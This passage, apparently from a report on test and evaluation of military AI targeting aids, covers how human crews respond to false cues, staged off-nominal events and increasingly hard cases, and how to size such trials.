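How far a crew should trust a cue also depends on how common targets are. Suppose an aid marks 95 percent of targets and mistakenly marks 5 percent of other objects. It examines 1,000 objects in a trial, of which 500 are targets, and then 1,000 in the field, of which 20 are targets.

| | Trial with 500 targets | Field with 20 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cues | 475 | 19 |
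| False cues | 25 | 49 |
| Share of cues that are correct | 95% | 28% |
| Targets among unmarked objects | 25 of 500 (5%) | 1 of 932 (0.1%) |

The aid is equally accurate in both cases. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, and *H* and *F* are now the shares of targets and other objects that the aid marks, then

share of cues that are correct = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*].

A crew in the trial can accept every cue and be right 95 percent of the time. If it keeps that habit in the field, it will accept 49 false cues for every 19 correct ones. In the trial, one in 20 unmarked objects is a target, so searching them is also worthwhile. In the field, the crew could check hundreds of unmarked objects without finding a target and may reasonably stop looking.

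Testers can draw the same wrong conclusions as the crew. They would see few commission errors because the trial included few false cues to act on, and they might see few omission errors because the crew had good reason to keep searching. Many published experiments have this weakness. Every image in See and colleagues' study contained a launcher, and every scene in Graybeal and colleagues' study contained an armed person. Such experiments can compare displays efficiently, but they can't show how crews will treat cues after weeks in which most have been false.

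### The best threshold for the detector may not be the best for the team

An aid usually gives each object a score and marks those above an alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more targets but produces more false cues. Robert Sorkin and David Woods showed mathematically in *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985) that the threshold that gives the best results for the detector alone may not be the best for the detector and the person together. The threshold determines how many alerts the person must check, which affects how carefully she checks them and how readily she believes them.

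The aid in the field example illustrates this. At its current, loose threshold, it marks 19 of the 20 targets and gives 49 false cues. A stricter threshold on the same detector would mark about 17 targets and give about 10 false cues. If a missed target is as bad as 25 false cues, the loose threshold is better for the detector alone, because its errors are equivalent to 74 false cues, compared with 85 for the stricter one.

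Now suppose a crew has ten minutes to check all the cues and makes more mistakes when it has to hurry.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cues to check | 68 | 27 |
| Time for each cue | 9 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Marked targets the crew confirms | 80% of 19 | 95% of 17 |
| False cues the crew confirms | 10% of 49 | 5% of 10 |
| Targets the team finds | 15 | 16 |
| False targets the team accepts | 5 | 0.5 |

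The team does better in both respects with the strict threshold, even though the detector misses more targets. If the crew had an hour to check the cues, it might confirm 95 percent of the marked targets at either threshold, and would then find two more targets with the loose one. Testers therefore need to try at least two thresholds with real crews under realistic time pressure.

De Maio and Becker (1994), in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, included this choice in a helicopter simulation with US Army aviators. The less sensitive of their two aids detected 60 percent of targets with an average of 3.6 false alarms per scan at the strict setting, and 90 percent with 19.8 false alarms at the loose setting. In a scene with 14 targets, the loose setting would produce about 32 detections, but one display mode showed only the 18 highest-priority ones. Aviators who relied on that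 mode would not have seen the rest, some of which could have been real targets.

Overall, the aids substantially reduced how long aviators exposed the helicopter while searching, without making their target lists less accurate. A loose threshold is therefore not always harmful, but testers have to check its effect with the display crews will use.

Soldiers may be able to change the threshold themselves. Monfort and colleagues warn that soldiers might set it too low because a missed target seems more dangerous than a false cue, and that the extra false cues might then make them miss more real targets. Testers could let crews adjust the threshold during some runs and see whether their results improve.

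### Crossing cues with targets

To find these effects, a trial has to include every combination of what an object is and what the aid does with it. The objects should include friendly vehicles and decoys as well as hostile vehicles, because crews can't fire on friendly vehicles if the trial has none. De Maio and Becker's scenes are a useful model for the background. They contained cows, rocks, dead trees and wrecked vehicles that the aid could misidentify as targets, and some scenes contained no targets.

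| Object | Aid marks it | Aid does not mark it | Crew has no aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile vehicle** | Does the crew accept a correct cue? | Does the crew miss it? (omission error) | How often does the crew miss it? |
| **Friendly vehicle** | Does the crew call it hostile? (commission error) | Does the crew still call it hostile? | How often does the crew call it hostile? |
| **Decoy or background object** | Does the crew call it hostile? (commission error) | Does the crew still call it hostile? | How often does the crew call it hostile? |

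The last column gives the unaided baseline. If crews call 9 percent of friendly vehicles hostile without the aid and 24 percent when the aid falsely cues the same vehicles, the false cues have added 15 percentage points to the error rate, not 24.

This comparison works only if the vehicles are equally difficult in each column. In a simulator, testers can mark a vehicle for some crews, leave it unmarked for others and show it to a third group without the aid. If the same crew does both aided and unaided runs, testers should vary the order and use different but equally difficult scenes. Cues that testers assign this way may not resemble the software's real mistakes, which often involve vehicles that people also find difficult, so some runs should use the real software's output, with unaided crews searching the same scenes.

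Targets in the trial should be about as common as they are in the field. Records from past missions can suggest a plausible range. Realistic rates make trials long, since 1,000 objects might include only 20 targets. Testers can shorten the trial by ending with a block that has many targets, once crews have got used to the normal rate, as long as they report that block's results separately.

For each cell of the table, testers should report the number of objects, the number of errors and how long the crew took. They can calculate *d′* and *c* from the shares of hostile and friendly vehicles that the crew called hostile. If cues lower *c* without raising *d′*, the programme could change the display or the rules for confirming a target. If *d′* is low with or without cues, crews probably need better images or more recognition training.

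Separate results also let planners predict what will happen when the aid faces a different enemy. Suppose unaided crews miss 20 percent of hostile vehicles. With the aid, they miss 4 percent of those it marks and 35 percent of those it doesn't. If *m* is the share of hostile vehicles that the aid marks, then

share of hostile vehicles missed = 4% × *m* + 35% × (1 − *m*).

When the aid marks 95 percent of hostile vehicles, crews miss only about 6 percent overall, and the aid looks very effective. If the enemy covers its vehicles with netting and the aid marks only 40 percent of them, crews miss about 23 percent, more than they would without the aid. The aid reduces misses only if it marks more than about 48 percent of hostile vehicles. This estimate assumes that netting doesn't make the vehicles harder for people to see and that crews keep searching in the same way, so testers would need to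 check it with camouflaged vehicles.

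## Injecting off-nominal events into trials

*Off-nominal events* are faults, wrong outputs or unusual situations outside the routine that a trial normally samples. Examples include a vehicle under netting, a lapsed order to hold fire and a broken identification system. A crew could finish an ordinary trial without meeting any of these. If such an event happens once in 500 sorties, a trial of 60 sorties has about an 11 percent chance of including it (1 − (499/500)^60 ≈ 0.11). Even if it did occur, testers would see how only one crew coped.

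Testers can instead insert the event themselves, without warning the crew. As with staged transfers of control, this shows how often crews fail when the event occurs, but not how often the event occurs. Testers have to estimate that from other evidence, such as maintenance records.

If an off-nominal event happens once in 500 sorties and crews fail 40 percent of the time when it does, they will fail on about one sortie in 1,250. If a trial injects the event into a tenth of its runs, they would fail in 4 percent of all runs, which is 50 times as often. Testers should therefore not present the trial's failure rate as a forecast.

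The US Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), already requires testers to evaluate whether users recognise and react to unexpected system behaviour. But it does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced the networks flown on the XQ-58A.

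### Mixing surprises with routine runs

In *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, Foyle and Hooey (2003) describe a method they had used in two simulator experiments on taxiing airliners. They had met engineers who used too few or too many off-nominal events. One feared that such events would contaminate the routine data and would consider them only in the last run. Two others, who were testing alerting systems, put an alert in every run or in about 90 percent of runs to avoid wasting simulator time, so participants would have been waiting for the next alert.

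Foyle and Hooey put off-nominal events in only 10 to 20 percent of runs, so that participants expect the system to work and use it as they normally would. Before the trial, testers rate how much each event is likely to disrupt the participants and the runs that follow. They scatter the mild and moderate events among the routine runs and save any highly disruptive one for the end, so that it can't affect the other runs.

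The table shows an event of each kind from their experiments, with an invented military counterpart.

| Source of the surprise | Event in the taxiing experiments | Expected disruption | Military counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or operations | Stop lights appear on the taxiway and the pilot has to brake hard | Moderate | A friendly convoy takes a road that the plan left empty |
| Another person | A controller directs the aircraft to the wrong concourse | Low | A ground crew passes on the wrong map reference |
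| Other equipment | An aircraft missing from the pilots' electronic map crosses in front of them | Moderate | A data link drops a friendly aircraft's track |
| The system under test | One display shows the captain, but not the first officer, a wrong route | High | Software labels a friendly vehicle as a missile launcher |

The wrong route received the highest rating because it could start an argument and make both pilots distrust the system. One first officer did tell the captain sharply that he needed to communicate more. The missing aircraft was less of a problem for later runs because pilots blamed the known limits of airport surveillance instead of the map under test.

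Participants may need to practise some events beforehand. Taxiway stop lights were not standard, so without practice, braking times would partly have measured whether pilots knew what the lights meant. Pilots did not need to practise avoiding another aircraft, and more than two or three such encounters in a day would have made them watch for the next one.

### How often pilots miss unexpected events

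*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft entering the runway or a warning light coming on. Overall, pilots missed 32 percent of these events. The table separates the first or only unexpected event in an experiment from later ones.

| Where the event appeared | Missed when it was the first surprise | Missed when it came later |
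|---|---|---|
| Outside the aircraft | 50% | 23% |
| On the cockpit instruments | 41% | 41% |

Suppose every crew in a trial met four events outside the aircraft, and crews missed the first event 50 percent of the time and each later event 23 percent of the time. The average miss rate would be (50 + 3 × 23) / 4, or about 30 percent. But a crew that meets a rare event in service is probably meeting it for the first time, so the relevant rate would be 50 percent.

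The effect of a first surprise may be smaller than the table suggests. The first-surprise studies more often used a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route and tends to keep the pilot's eyes inside the cockpit. Pilots missed 55 percent of first surprises outside the aircraft with this display and 33 percent without it. Wickens and colleagues found no first-surprise effect for events on the instruments. They had not expected this result and attributed it to other differences between the studies. Most operators of military AI watch screens, so the table's second row may describe them better than the first.

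Testers can measure the effect in their own crews by giving half the crews event A first and event B later, and reversing the order for the other half. If crews miss A 45 percent of the time when it comes first and 25 percent when it comes second, testers should report the first-exposure results separately.

Head-up displays, which show flight data in the pilot's forward view, help with most tasks. But in the pooled data, pilots using one missed 36 percent of unexpected events outside the aircraft, compared with 27 percent without one. A routine trial of the display could miss this difference. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) also found that several advanced cockpit displays made unexpected events harder to detect.

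### Preparing an event

A programme can draw events from its hazard analysis, from accident records and from its algorithm's known weaknesses. Foyle and Hooey asked experts and future users to suggest problems and rate how critical each one was. They then looked for what the most critical problems had in common, such as complacency, and designed events to test for it.

Each event should begin with a plausible cause and include everything that cause would do to the crew's displays and controls. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX left much of this out. The aircraft's MCAS software could push its nose down automatically. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS command by moving the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled. The pilots felt heavier controls, saw a wheel turn beside them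 and noticed the nose drop.

In the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, a wrong reading from one sensor set off MCAS. The same reading also shook the captain's control column and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," an NTSB official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). If Boeing had injected the false sensor reading and let the simulator generate its effects, its test pilots would have faced the same mixture of warnings.

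Testers next decide when the event will happen and what else the crew will be doing. The event should come after enough routine work for the crew to settle into habits, and at a different point in each run so that crews can't learn the timing. Wickens and colleagues built a computer model of where pilots look, which predicted six of the pooled miss rates to within 14 percentage points. For a single pilot watching a traffic display, it predicted a 52 percent chance of missing a surprise outside the aircraft, rising to 83 percent if the pilot was also dealing with an engine failure. Testers could use such a model to choose which combinations of event and workload to test in expensive runs, although nobody has shown that it works for drone or air-defence crews.

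The script has to cover what the automation does after the crew responds. If an operator asks for a second look at a target, the software should give every crew the same prepared answer. Anyone playing a controller or commander should also respond the same way to every crew. In the taxiing experiments, the controller corrected the wrong directions as soon as the pilots noticed them, or after 45 seconds if they had not.

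Before the first run, testers should also write down what will count as detection, correct diagnosis and recovery. The day before the 2018 crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. They noticed that the nose kept moving down, switched off the automatic trim and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to an engineer, but the sensor was still giving false readings on the next flight. That crew would have received full marks on a test that scored only recovery, even though the fault remained.

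Observers can give an event away by leaning forward or picking up a pen. The people who score the crews should preferably work from recordings, without knowing which runs contained an event. Two of them should score some of the same runs separately to check that the definitions are clear enough.

In the debriefing, before they reveal anything, testers should ask the crew what happened. They can then ask when the crew first had doubts and what caused them, and finally whether any of it seemed staged. Crews that guessed it was staged were probably more alert than they would be in service, so testers should count their results separately.

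### Choosing between live, simulated and replayed events

A live trial exposes crews to real radios, delays and weather, but each run is expensive and many faults are too dangerous to stage in the air. A simulator can repeat a dangerous event exactly for every crew. In a mixed trial, a real aircraft might fly over an empty range while the crew's screens show simulated vehicles. The Department of Defense advises starting mostly with simulation and adding real equipment as the system matures. It also cautions that inserted events may not capture all the complexity of real conditions.

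If the event is an algorithm's error, testers can fake it or replay a real one. A faked error is easy to schedule but may be easier to catch than the software's real mistakes. To get a real error, engineers can run the software on recorded images until it makes a suitable mistake, then show that mistake to every crew. The Air Force's DASH experiments, in which planning tools produced invalid recommendations, could have supplied real errors to replay.

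If the crew asks to see the vehicle from another side during a replay, the testers need a recording from that angle or a simulator that can draw it. A recorded error may also disappear in the next version of the software, so testers have to check that the current version still makes it.

Some crews may never meet the event because they have switched the automation off. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, at least one pilot in an earlier test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits turned the tool off before it could help. Testers should count such crews separately, because they avoided the error without detecting it. If many crews switch the tool off, the programme learns something about the tool that the event would not have shown.

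Using one event per crew preserves the surprise but yields only one result from each crew. Using several milder events produces more data but may make crews suspicious. Foyle and Hooey sometimes put two events in one run, with the less disruptive one first. For a military trial, a reasonable compromise is to scatter a few ordinary problems through the runs and finish with the event that matters most.

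Every event also needs an uneventful run for comparison, with the same route, workload and displays. Without one, testers could mistake a crew's ordinary slowness for a reaction to the event. They should also compare the crew's performance in the minutes before the event with the same part of the uneventful run. If the crew was already performing worse, it may have been tired or distracted.

### Safety and consent

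In a live trial, someone must be able to end an injected event before it causes harm. Humans aboard the X-62A, a modified F-16, could take control when AI flew it in a mock dogfight in September 2023, according to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* (2024). A safety pilot for an uncrewed aircraft has to know about the event in advance and should sit where the crew can't see preparations.

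Separate monitoring software can also bring the aircraft to a safe state if the aircraft exceeds set limits. But if the software intervenes before the crew does, the testers will not find out whether the crew would have recovered, so they have to record who or what ended the danger. All weapons should be inert or simulated. An event that would be dangerous if the crew missed it, such as an engine failure near the ground, should be tested in a simulator.

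The test team should write its stop rules before the trial as unambiguous limits, such as a minimum height or distance from another aircraft. The trial also needs a code word that means an emergency is real, because a crew that has met three staged faults may assume that a genuine fire warning is the fourth. The test team should also tell nearby units and air traffic controllers about the trial, in case they hear a staged emergency on the radio and respond to it.

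Surprising crews requires some deception, but they can agree to it in general terms. Testers can tell them that some runs may contain unannounced faults or false information, without saying which runs or what kind. The warning may make crews slightly more watchful, so every crew should get the same wording. Someone outside the chain of command should ask for consent, since a junior operator may find it hard to refuse a superior. Crews should be able to withdraw without explanation, and their results should stay out of their personnel files.

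Testers should tell a crew about the deception on the same day. An operator who has just fired on a simulated friendly vehicle may be upset, and a crew that believes a faked error was real may distrust the software later for no reason. Crews who are told promptly may warn their colleagues. Testers can ask them to keep quiet, run the crews close together or prepare several versions of the event, but they should not leave people misinformed for weeks to protect the surprise.

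### An event card for a confident wrong label

An event card puts all the instructions for one event in one place. This one concerns a real weakness that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021, after a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* that the program did well with a sensor that viewed a missile at a slant. With another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time but still reported 90 percent confidence. A crew that believed this figure would expect 10 wrong labels in every 100 and get about 75.

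The invented card below applies this weakness to Kite 2, the uncrewed aircraft from the earlier examples. A fighter crew directs it and must approve any attack.

| Item | Instructions |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Will the crew approve an attack on a friendly recovery truck that Kite 2 labels as a missile launcher? |
| **Place in the trial** | The last of ten runs, because the event may destroy the crew's trust in the software |
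| **Setting** | Kite 2 searches a narrow valley where it can see the road only from directly above. Intelligence reports say that launchers in the area fire within a few minutes of stopping |
| **Workload** | Twenty seconds before the label appears, Kite 1 reports low fuel and headquarters asks for a position |
| **Software's behaviour** | Kite 2 shows "missile launcher, 92 percent" and asks to attack. Another look from above gives the same label with 90 to 94 percent confidence. A look from the side, which takes 40 seconds to arrange, changes the label to "truck, 60 percent" |
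| **Other people's behaviour** | If the crew asks about friendly vehicles, headquarters takes 30 seconds to confirm that a recovery truck is in the valley. Nobody volunteers this |
| **Evidence within reach** | The enlarged image shows a crane. The map shows a friendly vehicle 400 metres away, in a position reported six minutes ago |
| **Detection** | The crew voices doubt about the label, or makes a check that it does not make on every target |
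| **Diagnosis** | Without prompting, the crew says that the vehicle is probably friendly or that the software is unreliable from above |
| **Recovery** | The crew refuses the attack or cancels it before launch, and warns headquarters about the label |
| **Failure** | The crew approves the attack and does not cancel it before launch. A crew that has not decided after three minutes counts as undecided |
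| **End of the run** | The run ends at the simulated launch, after recovery or after three minutes. The director stops it at once if a real fault occurs or an operator is distressed |
| **Comparison** | Other crews fly the same run with a real launcher in place of the truck, and Kite 2 labels it correctly with the same confidence |
| **Debriefing** | Ask what the crew thought the vehicle was and what the 92 percent meant to them. Then explain the event and say whether the error was real or faked |

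Suppose 9 of 20 crews approve the attack on the truck. If 17 of 20 comparison crews approve the attack on the launcher, many crews are probably telling the two vehicles apart. If only 10 of 20 approve it, crews are refusing about half of requests regardless of the vehicle, and the 11 that refused to attack the truck may not have noticed anything wrong. Testers could not distinguish these cases without the comparison run.

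The result would still not show whether the confidence figure misled anyone, so testers could show a third group of 20 crews the truck with the same wrong label but no percentage. If only 3 of them approved the attack, the programme would have good reason to remove the figure or correct it for the viewing angle.

### Events that nobody imagines

Testers can inject only the events they think of, so a trial may miss the kind of event that causes the next accident. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that overly narrow definitions of automation failure limit what researchers can explain, and reviews three aviation events that don't fit such a definition. A tester who thinks of failure as a breakdown would stage dead sensors and frozen screens, but probably not a transfer of steering like the one on the USS John S. McCain, where the equipment carried out every command.

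Error classifications can help testers find gaps in their list of off-nominal events. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) discusses one that sorts automation errors by their visible symptoms, and proposes another based on the skills, rules and knowledge that people use in their work. If a programme's list has no events in one category, its testers should at least ask why.

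As with hazard analyses, a programme can have two groups write events independently, where at least one group includes none of the system's designers. The overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many events both missed. Suppose one group writes 30 events and the other 24, with 12 on both lists. The second group has found 12 of the first group's 30 events, or 40 percent. If its 24 events are also 40 percent of all the events worth testing, there are about 60 in total. The two lists contain 42 different events, so about 18 are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both groups tend to think of the obvious events.

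In free play, an opposing force tries to defeat the crew by any means the safety rules allow. It might discover that parking launchers beside recovery trucks makes the software mislabel both. But each crew then faces a different fight, so their results are hard to compare. The Department of Defense also warns that simulated adversaries may not behave like real ones. Free play is therefore better for finding events than for measuring how often crews fail. Testers can turn what the opposing force discovers into an event card and give it to crews who have not seen the event.

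Computers can search far more cases than people can. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends automated searches for conditions in which a system's output changes rapidly or falls outside the usual pattern. For Kite 2, a program could vary the viewing angle, light and distance over thousands of simulated images until it found where the label changed from "truck" to "launcher". The results would depend on how well the simulation represents the real sensor, and someone would still have to choose which conditions to vary. The search also tests only the software, so testers would have to show crews the cases it found to learn whether the crews notice the error.

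## Measuring how team performance falls as cases get harder

An injected event tests how crews handle one problem. If 9 of 20 crews approve an attack on a recovery truck that the software labels a launcher, testers still don't know how many would approve it if the truck were half hidden, or if the software reported 60 percent confidence instead of 92. They can learn more by arranging cases from easy to hard and measuring how performance changes.

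Joint Activity Testing is a method for measuring how team performance falls as cases get harder. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo, David Woods and colleagues at Ohio State University began developing it in 2020, mainly for medicine and defence, according to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes it as evaluating people and machines together as the challenge to them increases.

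To test software that labels vehicles for image analysts, testers would first sort images into levels of difficulty. The images have to include some on which the software is right, some on which it is roughly right and some on which it is badly wrong. Testers would then split the images into two sets, with the same number at each level in both. Half of the analysts would work on the first set with the software and the second without it, and the other half would do the reverse.

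The testers then plot the analysts' scores against difficulty, with one line for aided work and one for unaided. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls these plots "Joint Performance Graphs" and calls a collapse in performance in critical cases "brittleness." A second plot should show the time taken, because analysts may stay accurate on hard images only by working too slowly for the mission.

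### Reading the plot

The table gives invented results for 1,000 images.

| Difficulty | Images | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 400 | 360 (90%) | 392 (98%) |
| 2 | 250 | 210 (84%) | 235 (94%) |
| 3 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 168 (84%) |
| 4 | 100 | 70 (70%) | 60 (60%) |
| 5 (hardest) | 50 | 30 (60%) | 15 (30%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **830 (83%)** | **870 (87%)** |

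With the aid, analysts get 65 more images right on the three easier levels but 25 fewer on the two harder ones, and the aid halves their accuracy at level 5. Judged by the last row alone, the aid looks like a success because that row combines all the levels into a net gain of 40 images.

Without the aid, accuracy falls gradually as cases get harder, so analysts get some warning from their increasing errors that conditions are becoming too hard. With the aid, accuracy stays high up to level 3 and then drops sharply. The two lines cross between levels 3 and 4, and beyond that point analysts are less accurate with the aid than without it. A programme could tell analysts to ignore the aid on these harder cases, but only if they can recognise in service that an image belongs to level 4 or 5.

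As with the mix of friendly and hostile vehicles, a different mix of easy and hard cases can reverse the overall result. If all five difficulty levels were equally common, analysts would average about 77 percent without the aid and 73 percent with it.

Testers should trust a crossing between the aided and unaided lines more than the steepness of either line. Levels 1 to 5 rank cases by difficulty, but the step from 4 to 5 may be much larger than the step from 1 to 2. Changing the spacing between levels can make a sharp drop look gradual, but the aided line will still be below the unaided one at levels 4 and 5.

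Morey and Rayo also want the method to help testers anticipate situations they have not tested. This is risky if the tested cases are too easy. If the invented trial had stopped at level 3, a straight line through the aided results for levels 2 and 3 would have predicted 74 percent at level 4 and 64 percent at level 5. The aided results at those levels were actually 60 and 30 percent. Testers should therefore keep adding harder cases until performance clearly breaks down or the cases become harder than any the crews could plausibly meet.

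### The nurse study

The laboratory's earlier projects mostly had 20 to 30 participants. For a much larger study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants scored well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

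All participants saw a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four conditions:

- no help from AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- AI annotations that pointed out relevant data on the display
- both the prediction and the annotations

The researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct. When the predictions were most misleading, participants did 96 to 120 percent worse than without AI.

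A loss can exceed 100 percent because the researchers measured changes in concern as a share of the gap between unaided ratings for emergency and non-emergency patients. Suppose unaided nurses gave emergency patients an average of 7 and the others an average of 4. A 100 percent loss would then be a three-point shift in the wrong direction, so that a patient close to collapse received a 4, the usual rating for someone in no danger.

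An average could easily have hidden this. Taking the middle of each range, the gain is 60 percent and the loss 108 percent. If a share *q* of cases had the most misleading predictions and all the rest had the most correct ones,

average change = 60 × (1 − *q*) − 108 × *q*.

If predictions were misleading in one case out of ten, nurses would still appear to do 43 percent better on average. The average would turn negative only when *q* reached about 36 percent.

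Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference to participants' performance, even when the data they pointed to did not support the prediction. The annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's, but weaker. Rayo told the university that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "roundly overwhelmed" any effect the annotations had.

This fits with a paper from the same laboratory. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) ranks a recommendation as a more assertive way to present a machine's conclusions than highlighting, and warns that assertive but misleading interjections can substantially degrade performance. But the nurse study's prediction differed from its annotations in both content and appearance, so the researchers would need to show the same percentage in small grey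 type to find out how much of the harm came from the red bar.

Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the predictions were right. The researchers believe that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients. They do not think that participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI. If the researchers are right, telling operators to stay alert may not help much.

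The study is large enough to make its results for those ten patients fairly precise, but ten other patients might have produced a different pattern. The most striking figures come from the extremes of a short list, so a few unusual cases could have strongly affected them.

### Building a difficulty scale for a military task

Cases that are hard for people may be easy for software, and vice versa. In the nurse study, the algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom unaided nurses judged easily, and its misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge them. Ranking cases only by how hard nurses found them would have put some of the worst harm at the easy end of the plot. Testers therefore need one scale for case difficulty and another for how badly the aid misleads.

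Morey and Rayo's short description of the method does not explain how to build either scale for a military task, so testers would have to work this out. For difficulty, they could start with things they can measure before anyone sees the images, such as the number of pixels across a vehicle or the share of it under netting. They could change one of these at a time, for example by showing the same truck with 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent of its outline covered. They would then not have to decide whether netting is worse than a blurred image.

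Real cases combine several difficulties, and a physical measure may not match what people find hard. Testers could ask experienced analysts to rank the cases by difficulty independently, or have a separate group of analysts work through the cases without the aid and count their mistakes. For a crew that directs several aircraft, the images may matter less than the number of requests arriving at once or the time left to answer them, so the scale should also include those.

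The second scale is easier to calculate. If the software gives a probability *p* that a vehicle is hostile, and *t* is 1 for a hostile vehicle and 0 for a friendly one, then

aid's error = |*t* − *p*|.

If the software rates a friendly truck as 92 percent likely to be hostile, the error is 0.92. For a real launcher with the same rating, the error is 0.08. A rating of 50 percent gives an error of 0.5 for either vehicle. Engineers can calculate these errors from recorded images before any crew takes part.

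With three levels on each scale, the trial has nine kinds of case. Testers may have to search hard for images that people find easy but the software gets badly wrong. These images are worth finding because they show whether crews keep trusting what they see when the software gives a different answer with high confidence.

### Ranking the cases after the results are in

If testers wait for the results and call the lowest-scoring cases the hardest, their argument is circular. Performance is then bound to fall as difficulty rises, because they used performance to define difficulty.

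The mistake can even produce a crossing when the aid has no effect. Suppose ten images are equally hard. Ten analysts judge each image with the aid and ten others judge it without, and everyone has a 70 percent chance of being right. By luck, the aided analysts will do better on some images than on others. If testers rank the images by the aided scores and split them in half, the aided analysts will average roughly 80 percent on the "easy" half and 60 percent on the "hard" half. The unaided analysts, whose luck was different, will average about 70 percent on both. On the plot, the aid will appear to help on easy cases and harm on hard ones.

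Ranking the images by the unaided scores would create the opposite illusion, that the aid helps analysts on hard cases. Testers can avoid both illusions by using a separate group to rank the cases and by fixing the difficulty levels before the first run. They should also write down in advance which scale they will use, because if they try netting, distance, viewing angle and time of day after the trial, one of them will probably show a sharp drop in performance by chance. If they think of a better scale later, they can check it on new cases.

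### From nurses to military operators

There appears to be no published trial of the method with military operators. Morey and Rayo report using it in healthcare and intelligence analysis, and the Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab's *Joint Activity Testing* mentions an October 2021 poster on the method's use in four domains. The university lists defence as a possible application but does not name a military user.

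The closest documented work is a project called Big Brother. The Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab describes it as a study of whether a computer analytic can help people understand full-motion video, such as the drone footage that military analysts watch. Its stated purpose was to evaluate teams for "graceful extensibility", meaning how well they cope with challenges beyond those they were prepared for. But according to The Lantern, Ohio State's student newspaper, the plan was to have student volunteers watch video of a game of capture the flag. The researchers intended to pick out the useful cues and add them to the video themselves, without using a real AI.

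An analyst who sees "launcher, 92 percent" beside an image is still in a similar position to a nurse who sees a percentage beside a patient's vital signs, because both have evidence on the same screen that could show the machine is wrong. A programme would be unwise to assume that its analysts will use that evidence, or that adding an explanation will make them do so, until it has tested this with its own displays.

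The size of the harm is less likely to carry over. A nurse's concern can drop by two points without changing what she does next, whereas a decision to fire is yes or no. The study tested individual judgements, so it offers little evidence on whether crew members would correct one another. No one tried to deceive the nurses' AI, as an enemy might with decoys.

Most of the participants were also students, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how much experience helps. The researchers argue that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. In a radiology experiment described in BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, an AI assistant gave wrong assessments of some mammograms. On those scans, the accuracy of inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists fell from around 80 percent to about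 22 percent, while that of very experienced radiologists fell from nearly 80 percent to 45 percent. Experience seems to have reduced the harm in this experiment, but a trial with only very experienced radiologists would still have found a large drop in accuracy.

The developers acknowledge that Joint Activity Testing, like other joint trials, is slow and expensive, and that it takes expertise to plan. They are working on software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier. They report that every test so far has revealed significant vulnerabilities in technologies that had looked impressive in isolation. Independent teams should check how often the method raises a false alarm. If it always finds problems, it can help a programme choose between two aids only if it also shows which one has the worse problems.

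Military testers also struggle to find enough participants. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a conference session by specialists from several countries, estimates that most systems will get tens of participants at best, and that no validated simulation can yet replace them. A trial with 20 crews could not match the nurse study's 462 participants, and dividing each crew's limited time among nine kinds of case would leave only a few results for each kind.

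## How many crews and events a trial needs

Suppose 20 crews each meet the recovery truck that Kite 2 labels as a launcher, and all 20 refuse the attack. The programme can't conclude that crews never approve it. Even if one crew in ten would approve the attack, all 20 crews in a trial would refuse it about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

### What a trial without failures proves

If *p* is the true chance that a crew fails, and one crew's result does not affect another's, the chance that *n* crews all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a trial this clean would happen only 5 percent of the time:

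(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 crews, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9 percent. To bring it down to 1 percent, testers solve the same equation for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

They therefore need 299 exposures without a failure. If one crew fails, they need 473 in total. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that surgeons use a shortcut from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If none of *n* crews fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is 15 percent for 20 crews and 1 percent for 300.

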